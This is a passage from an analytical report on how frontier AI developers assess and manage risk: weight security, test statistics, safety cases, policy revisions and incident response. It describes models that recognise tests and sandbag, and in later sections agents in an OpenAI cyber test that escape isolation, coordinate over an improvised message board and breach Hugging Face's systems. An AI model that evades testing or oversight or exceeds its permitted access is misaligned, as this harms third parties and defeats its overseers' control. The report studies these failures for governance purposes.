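| Microsoft | High risk in a tracked capability | Enough to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Meta | Critical risk | Access for a few experts, with security as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
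| xAI | Already in place | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state |
| Anthropic | The model helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic | The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 for more uses, with roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |

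Google DeepMind's choice of level 2 for a model that could help with weapons is surprising, since RAND's definition of that level leaves out insiders. The company may protect such a model better than its framework recommends. The attacker that a company names is also more informative than the level number, because the same number can mean different things. G42's own level 2 is meant to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, which RAND deals with at SL4 and SL5.

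Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. It also doubts that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires, will be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

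Companies give their own accounts of their security. xAI, for example, states that its standards are enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, but the passage METR quotes includes no evidence. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with little to check.

### The expected loss from theft

A developer can decide how much to spend on protection by calculating an expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose it puts the chance of losing its weights at 2 per cent a year and the resulting loss at $5 billion:

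0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

A measure that cuts the chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent saves an expected $50 million a year. The company should install it if it costs no more than that, so it should accept a price of $20 million a year but not $80 million.

RAND's experts estimated the feasibility of a single operation, but a valuable company faces many. If there are twenty independent attempts in a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent.

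Such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Halving the chance would be worth $12.5 million a year if the true figure is 0.5 per cent, and $200 million a year if it is 8 per cent. A measure that does this for $10 million is worth buying across the whole range. Because a more precise estimate is useful only when it could change the decision, the company can buy the measure without one.

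A company that considers only its own losses will spend far too little on security when other people bear most of the loss, even if its estimates are perfect. If a thief could use the model to cause $45 billion of harm outside the company, the total loss would be $50 billion, and halving the chance of theft would be worth $500 million a year to society. The company would save only $50 million of that.

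Expected loss also treats a certain cost of $100 million as equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. A company that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to pay more than $100 million to avoid that risk. Even so, managers using this method agree on what a theft would be and can debate specific estimates, such as the number of attempts or the value of the weights.

### Why behaviour is harder to assess

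It is often unclear what counts as a failure in a model's behaviour. Testers of ordinary software can check a program's behaviour against its specification, but no one can write a complete specification for a model that answers questions on almost any subject. Anthropic has published a "Constitution" describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, and plans to assess whether they are in line with the document's "spirit". That requires judgement, so two careful assessors may disagree.

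Models can also develop abilities unexpectedly. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer that tests only for known dangers could miss such a change.

Tests may understate a model's ability, because a low score can result from poor instructions, missing tools or too little time. Millions of users will together try far more approaches than any test team.

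Unlike a stolen file, which stays the same when an auditor examines it, a model's behaviour may also change when the model recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and they use "sandbagging" for a model's performing below its real ability. Both can occur without human-like cunning, since training can reward different behaviour in situations that look different. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

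Severity is also hard to estimate. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That gives companies a threshold but doesn't help them predict which model would cross it, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and how quickly someone intervenes.

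Aviation and nuclear power improved their risk estimates partly by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can depend on this, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because AI abilities may improve faster than safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does provide some experience to learn from, describing incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use.

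Expected loss is almost useless when the probability of a catastrophe is this uncertain. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and its yearly chance could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected loss is between $1 million and $1 billion a year. A developer should barely react to the lower figure but should reorganise the company in response to the higher one.

### What 10,000 successful tests establish

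Suppose a developer tries to solve the problem by running 10,000 tests, and the model never fails. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, because a model with any higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such sets of 10,000 tests.

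After *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A popular model may have 100 million uses in a short time, so even a low bound can allow many failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | About 3 million |
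| 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 million | About 3 in a million | About 300 |
| 300 million | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 |

The true number of failures could be well below this bound, even zero, but 10,000 successful tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures. A developer may accept that many if they are harmless mistakes. But if a single failure could help someone make a weapon, the developer would need about 300 million successful tests to limit the expected number of failures to one.

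Even this weak guarantee holds only if real use resembles the tests. Results on short questions are a poor guide to what a model will do during a long task with access to email. Test sets often contain many variations on a few scenarios, and 10,000 variations on 100 scenarios may be hardly more informative than 100 tests. Some users also deliberately look for failures, and anyone who finds one can repeat it or tell others.

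Evaluation awareness is worse, because extra tests do not reduce the problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even a million successful tests do not show how it behaves in use. Monitoring real use gives a developer more representative evidence, but people are already exposed to the risk while the developer collects it.

### Capability thresholds and if-then promises

Capability thresholds let a developer act without estimating a probability. The developer promises stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, which Anthropic calls an "if-then" commitment in its announcement of the third version of its policy.

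Stelling and colleagues set out a more exact version, in which a developer pairs a measure of danger with a measure of how well its safeguards work. For instance, if a model scores above 50 per cent on a set of biology tasks, its filters must catch 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests in a standard test. If they cannot, the developer pauses. The developer should also explain why these thresholds keep the remaining risk at a level it has decided to accept. In practice, companies tend to describe that level in words such as "acceptable" or "severe" and give no measurable condition.

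The approach assumes that tests can detect a threshold before a model crosses it, but a test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous. Anthropic reported a problem of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

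Anthropic has also moved away from fixed levels of protection. In version 3.4 of its policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards it will then need. For each threshold, the company recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This is more honest than a precise rule based on a poor test, but it makes it harder to tell when a developer has broken a promise.

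The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard some abilities are to measure. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computation, the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. To apply this rule, the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Its August report lists updates to this threshold and to the one for new chemical and biological weapons.

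An if-then promise also depends on the developer keeping the "then" part when doing so is expensive. Anthropic no longer promises to follow all of its recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. If it has clear evidence that it is the only developer that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

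### Safety margins

An AI developer can leave a safety margin by strengthening its safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load. If a score of 50 per cent would be dangerous and scores might rise by 15 points before the next test, the developer should act at 35 per cent. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly.

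An AI developer setting a safety margin has no equivalent of a bridge engineer's tables of steel strength, and has to guess how quickly ability will grow and how much its tests have missed. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, better instructions alone raised a score from 35 to 55 per cent, which would have used up a 15-point margin in an afternoon. A margin also depends on scores that still rise as models improve, and by August 2026 the scores on Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer did.

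A larger margin leads a developer to take more precautions for models that turn out to be harmless. Those precautions are easier to justify when they are security measures the company will eventually need anyway than when they delay a product for a long time.

Having safeguards ready well before the ability they are meant to contain also provides a margin. Anthropic's roadmap describes automated research as plausible as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it also postponed the first phase of its more experimental security projects from May to September to concentrate on that programme. If automated research does arrive as early as the roadmap suggests, Anthropic's models could reach the threshold before the security improvements are finished.

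### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, similar to the assurance case that Kroll and colleagues recommend. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. If the threshold concerns AI research abilities, the framework also requires one before large-scale use inside the company.

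Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | Tests drew out its full ability |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it | The safeguards work against this model and its users |
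| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | Its behaviour under test carries over to real use |

The simplest safety argument is usually that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, but this becomes less plausible as models improve. Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage by its models to rely heavily on what the models cannot do, and later ones to need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the models tend to behave. These later arguments depend more on control and alignment, which are harder to establish than inability.

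The August Risk Report, an unusually detailed example, uses eight main claims to argue about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that undiscovered severe misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the models and an assessment of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

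Weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion if they are sufficiently independent. Two checks that each miss a fault one time in five will both miss it one time in 25 if they fail independently, but one time in five if they always fail together. Evaluation awareness could make several of Anthropic's checks fail together, since earlier and current models may both have behaved well because they recognised the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it may underestimate how common such awareness is and how strong its models' covert capabilities are.

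The company is also less confident about what would happen if the "very unlikely" case occurred, describing its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment of this kind. Its overall argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, which is the part hardest to confirm by testing.

A safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment.

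### Precaution

When neither tests nor arguments settle whether a model is dangerous, a developer can act as if it is. OpenAI did this in August 2026, according to Axios, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This reverses the burden of proof, since under an ordinary threshold a developer adds safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous.

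The case for precaution assumes that a delay will reduce the risk because the developer will learn something or build better safeguards, and that competitors will not use the time to release something worse. Anthropic's policy objects that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but every leading company can use it to excuse itself from stopping.

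Reports differ on what Anthropic's November 2026 pause delayed. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to the model's release. The difference matters for risk assessment because a delay in training postpones the model's new abilities, along with the risks from theft and from its use inside the company. If Anthropic delays only the release, it already has weights that someone could steal and a model that its own staff can connect to sensitive systems.

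A six-week delay is more than a third of the roughly 110 days between major models, a substantial sacrifice for a company competing to release them. CyberScoop reports that Dario Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This leaves the company to judge its own progress. It could make its decision easier to check by publishing beforehand which improvements it expects to complete in the six weeks and what results would lead it to wait longer.

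## Periodic reassessment of models, safeguards and rules

Even a careful risk assessment describes a model only as it was when tested. In 2002 the OECD asked for continual reassessment but gave no timetable, so frontier developers have had to choose their own. They have to review the model, its safeguards and the policy that governs both. These go out of date for different reasons, so a developer that retests its models on time may still be relying on an old filter or an obsolete threshold.

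### What goes out of date

People can get more out of a model after it has been trained. Users find better instructions, developers connect the model to new tools, and further training adds skills. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic left some headroom in its tests because someone might improve a model in the following months, either through the company's customisation service or after stealing it. The policy describes the size of this effect as very difficult to estimate.

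Safeguards can weaken while the model stays the same, because attackers learn from one another and can publish wording that defeats a filter the day they find it. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to re-approve its "ASL-3" safeguards, the stronger of its two defined sets, at least once a year. A yearly review is too slow for filters, so the company also had to monitor them and promptly repair any that users had defeated.

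Policies become outdated because they were written for earlier models. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the chapter, but they warned in a statement published with it that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

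### Time, computation and events

A reassessment trigger is the elapsed time, added computation or event that requires a developer to assess a risk again. METR compared 12 frontier safety frameworks in December 2025, and all but those of xAI, Cohere and Nvidia stated when or how often the company would test its models. The nine that did differ considerably, and some companies have changed their triggers.

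| Framework | Elapsed time | Growth | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 months | 4 times the effective computation | |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | 6 months of accumulated improvements | 4 times the effective computation | Responsible Scaling Officer asks for a full assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No figure | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
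| OpenAI, 2023 | No fixed interval | 2 times the effective computation | Major advance in methods |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed interval | No figure | New frontier model, major change in how a model is deployed, or unexpected jump in ability |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 3 months of further training | 6 times the effective computation | |
| Naver, 2024 | 3 months | 6 times the performance | |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 6 months | No figure | During and after initial training, and before deployment |
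| G42, 2025 | Throughout a model's life | No figure | Deeper tests if early ones cannot rule out a dangerous ability |

Effective computation accounts for better training methods as well as additional computing power. A fourfold increase means the improvement a developer would expect from training the earlier model with four times the computation. Anthropic had no such measure for improvements made after initial training, so it tracked those in calendar months. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. Once a model met either one, the company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

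Time limits are the easiest reassessment rules for outsiders to check. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of revisions that it once completed its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Nobody could have identified that delay under a rule that required testing "regularly". But a fixed deadline is not tied to what the developer is doing, and it may fall just before an important change.

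A trigger based on training computation can take effect during training, before anyone has used the model. But improvements from better tools or from spending more computation on each answer won't set it off.

Event triggers tie reassessment directly to such changes, but they work only if someone recognises the event. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff could therefore use a model for some time before the 30 days begin. Deciding whether risks are "significantly" greater also takes judgement, whereas "four times" was a numerical standard, though difficult to measure.

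Signatories to the EU Code must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again whenever they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. They must also define and justify their own trigger points for lighter tests. The European Commission suggests basing these on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses to answer, or what it can reach and do.

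The signatory has to assess the framework itself every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework or its own compliance is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. The signatory has to ask whether the framework suits the models it expects to build over the next 12 months, and record any times it failed to follow the framework and why.

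### How much can change between reviews

METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

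| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |

Suppose a developer's best model can complete two-hour tasks today, and a dangerous project would take a skilled person ten hours. If the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months, they would reach ten hours after a little over nine months, almost three months before a yearly review. A review after six months would find a limit of 5.7 hours, but the developer should act then because the limit would reach 16 hours by the next six-monthly review. At this rate, the limit grows about 2.8-fold between six-monthly reviews, so the developer needs to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches about 35 per cent of the dangerous level, or 12.5 per cent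 if reviews are yearly.

The time needed to complete a review widens the gap. A six-month interval plus a month of testing allows growth of 3.4 times. Anthropic's current Risk Reports have a similar problem, because each may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The latest public report could be seven months out of date just before the next one appears, although the company must also publish separate analyses of some new models in between.

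How soon a computation trigger takes effect depends on how quickly training runs grow. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a fourfold trigger takes effect after ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. A twofold trigger takes about five months and a sixfold trigger about 13. If better methods also tripled the value of each unit of computation every year, a rate Anthropic uses in an illustration, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year. A fourfold trigger based on effective computation would then take effect after about six months, roughly when the calendar trigger in version 2.2 does.

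These figures do not measure danger directly. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and a 50% success rate may be enough for some kinds of misuse but not others. The trend also describes successive models from the whole industry, so it does not mean that a model already on sale doubles its abilities every four months, or that each company improves steadily. A company may release nothing for months and then make a large jump. The calculation does show that a year is a long time between reviews for a frontier developer, and that longer intervals require larger safety margins.

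More frequent testing can make each test less thorough. When Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, it explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The concern is reasonable, and the EU Code addresses it by combining frequent light tests with occasional full assessments.

### xAI's framework in 2025

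Companies also revise their rules for when and how they will test. xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and the company said it would release a revised version within three months. The revised version is dated 20 August 2025, about six months after the draft.

In the August version, xAI set numerical limits for two risks. For misuse, its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, they should give dishonest answers less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

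A numerical limit makes a breach easier to identify, but it can be very lenient. A model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of these tests would pass. METR's comparison shows that the revision also did not settle when xAI would test its models, and METR found no conditions in it for halting development. A company can therefore make its framework look more precise without stating when it would halt development.

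### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies in saying what would make it stop training or deploying a model. It described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide even a temporary equivalent, it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

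Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

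Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models appear before they finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place.

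Anthropic also cited competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to expensive safeguards or a pause.

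Anthropic replaced the promise with Risk Reports, a public roadmap of goals, and several commitments that depend on competitors. If all of its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will at least match their protection and delay its models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its models.

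GovAI's researchers point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if others did not adopt them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The researchers accept that acting alone is a real problem, and they doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old rule. But they think the company could have promised more regardless of what other companies did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

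Zvi approves of Anthropic announcing the change openly, well before it had to choose between the rule and a product, but he still considers the change a broken promise. He argues that people relied on the earlier policy and that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also thinks the old exception was much narrower than the new approach. It covered cases where another developer was already creating the danger and Anthropic would add little to it, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold.

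The dispute is partly about what counts as a commitment. One critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

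Karnofsky's point about new policies is fair but does not fully answer the critic, because a reader can expect a policy's details to change and still assume that its central promise will survive. A company can still pause without having promised to, and Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover. But the promise would have told outsiders in advance which circumstances required a pause, and without it they have to wait for Anthropic's judgement each time.

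### Learning or weakening

Changing a policy is not evidence of bad faith, since a developer that never revised its rules would still be using tests from 2023. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that it is bad or harmless. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because the company usually has the best evidence about whether an old rule worked, but they can look at the direction and timing of the changes and at what replaced the old rule.

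Anthropic's revisions have gone in both directions:

| Date | Change | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Mixed |
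| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier through a defeated filter | Looser |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; Risk Reports and roadmap added | Ambiguous tests and the limits of acting alone | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Stricter |
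| July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some material is too sensitive for a growing company | Tighter security, less internal scrutiny |

If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, five loosening changes in a row would occur by chance only one time in 32. Such a run would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the first version might have been too strict throughout. Counting changes also gives minor and major ones equal weight. For example, giving the Trust power over outside reviews is useful, but it does not make up for losing a promise to stop.

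A change made to a rule just before it would have become burdensome deserves particular attention. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company's explanation is plausible for the weapons risks it had in mind, because a user who defeats a filter can share the method with many others. But the standard became easier to meet just as the company had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change a year earlier.

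On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. It also removed the old threshold's requirement that the company make a positive case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

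There is also evidence that Anthropic learned from experience. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it did not think the old threshold required one, and its later Risk Reports cover much of the same ground. The company may reasonably have decided that regular reports were better than arguing over whether a model had crossed an unclear line. But the change also removed the obligation to reach a satisfactory answer, because Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

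It is easier to believe that a company changed a rule because it learned something if the new rule could still produce a result the company would dislike. A developer that replaces a poor test with a better one that its current model might fail is still constrained. If it instead replaces the test with a general statement of its own judgement, it may be just as honest about the evidence, but outsiders lose a way to find out that a model has fallen short.

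### What a changelog adds

A changelog lists the revisions to a document, usually with dates and reasons. It prevents a company from quietly replacing an old promise and lets outsiders look for patterns like those in the table above. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what has changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

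A company also chooses what to put in its changelog. On its website, Anthropic described the March 2025 revision as adding new thresholds and a commitment to re-evaluate them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It disclosed only in the longer changelog inside the policy that it had also abandoned its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which the new commitment replaced.

The website offers comparisons that highlight every altered word for several minor revisions, but not for version 3.0. This is understandable, since almost everything in a complete rewrite would be highlighted, but it left readers with the least help on the most important revision. The policy's own entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement. GovAI's researchers had to work out for themselves that radiological and nuclear risks were no longer in the policy, and they found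 no explanation there for the removal.

Under the EU Code, signatories must explain how and why they changed their framework each time they update it, and give the AI Office the complete text within five business days of confirming the update. This lets an outside body compare versions, including passages the public cannot see, although the company still writes the explanation.

A developer that completely rewrites its rules could publish a list of its old promises and mark each one as kept, changed or dropped. The list would be most useful if it also recorded, for each promise, whether any of the developer's current models would have broken it.

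## Incident response and responsibility shared with outside parties

A serious incident calls for an immediate reassessment, even if the developer's next review is not yet due. Putting the OECD's response principle into practice takes five steps: the organisation detects the incident, contains it, tells the people affected, finds the causes and changes its practices. The steps can overlap, since a victim may need a warning long before anyone knows the cause. Each step takes more work when the intruder is the developer's own model.

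| Step | Ordinary intrusion | Intrusion by a developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice an outsider in the network | Notice a model doing something its task does not permit |
| Contain | Disconnect machines and cancel passwords | Stop every running copy of the model as well |
| Tell those affected | Warn customers and partners | Warn strangers whose systems the model reached |
| Find causes | Trace the weakness that let the intruder in | Work out what in the model's training or instructions led to the behaviour |
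| Change practice | Repair the weakness and update procedures | Retrain the model or redesign the test, then check that the change worked |

Telling those affected by an incident is separate from telling the public. For example, a developer can privately warn the owner of a server on the day it discovers an intrusion, and publish the details after the owner has repaired the damage. Delaying the private warning is usually worse than delaying publication, because owners cannot protect themselves from an intrusion they do not know about.

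### Dividing the duties by contract

A developer may rent computers from a cloud provider, hire outsiders to test its models and sell access to customers, so it does not control every step of its response to an incident. Cloud providers call the usual division of duties "shared responsibility". The provider protects its data centres and keeps its customers' systems apart, while those customers, including the developer, secure what they run there.

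A case from July 2026 illustrates the limits of this division. In its technical report on that month's intrusions, OpenAI describes how its agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud host. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation had held, so it had apparently done its part. But the intruder came from OpenAI, which was not a party to the agreement between Modal and its customer, and a contract normally binds only its parties.

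Contracts for AI work therefore need to cover harm to strangers. One sensible division gives each duty to the party that controls the relevant system:

| Party | Duties it is best placed to carry out | What its contract should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choose which safeguards to switch off for a test, monitor the model, stop all copies | Who can order a stop and how soon others must hear of it |
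| Cloud host | Keep customers apart, preserve logs, disconnect machines | Which logs it will hand over and how quickly |
| Outside tester | Seal the test environment, define the permitted targets, watch each run | When it must tell the developer and any third party |
| Customer | Limit what an agent can reach, approve risky actions | Who pays if the agent goes beyond its permitted access |

Developers and testers need to take particular care over their arrangements because testers often run models whose safeguards the developer has deliberately weakened. If each assumes the other has checked the network, it may go unchecked. After two such incidents, OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions, and notification.

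### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. Its monitoring and security staff were supposed to notice if that isolation failed. The dates come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

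| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
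| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and informs Hugging Face |
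| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI took much longer to recognise the problem than to disclose it. The breach began 14 days after the June alert, and another eight days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. Once it had made the connection, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and published its first account the next.

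Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in use in May.

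The on-call staff in June faced a difficult judgement because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers. An alert that would be alarming elsewhere may look like the test working properly. To monitor such a test, security staff need to know what it permits so they can compare that with what the agents do.

OpenAI handled the more familiar part of the July outage well. On 6 July, a day after responders found the compromise, it reported the weakness in the internal service to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to suppliers, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for dealing with agents that were secretly co-operating, and it restarted the tests the next day.

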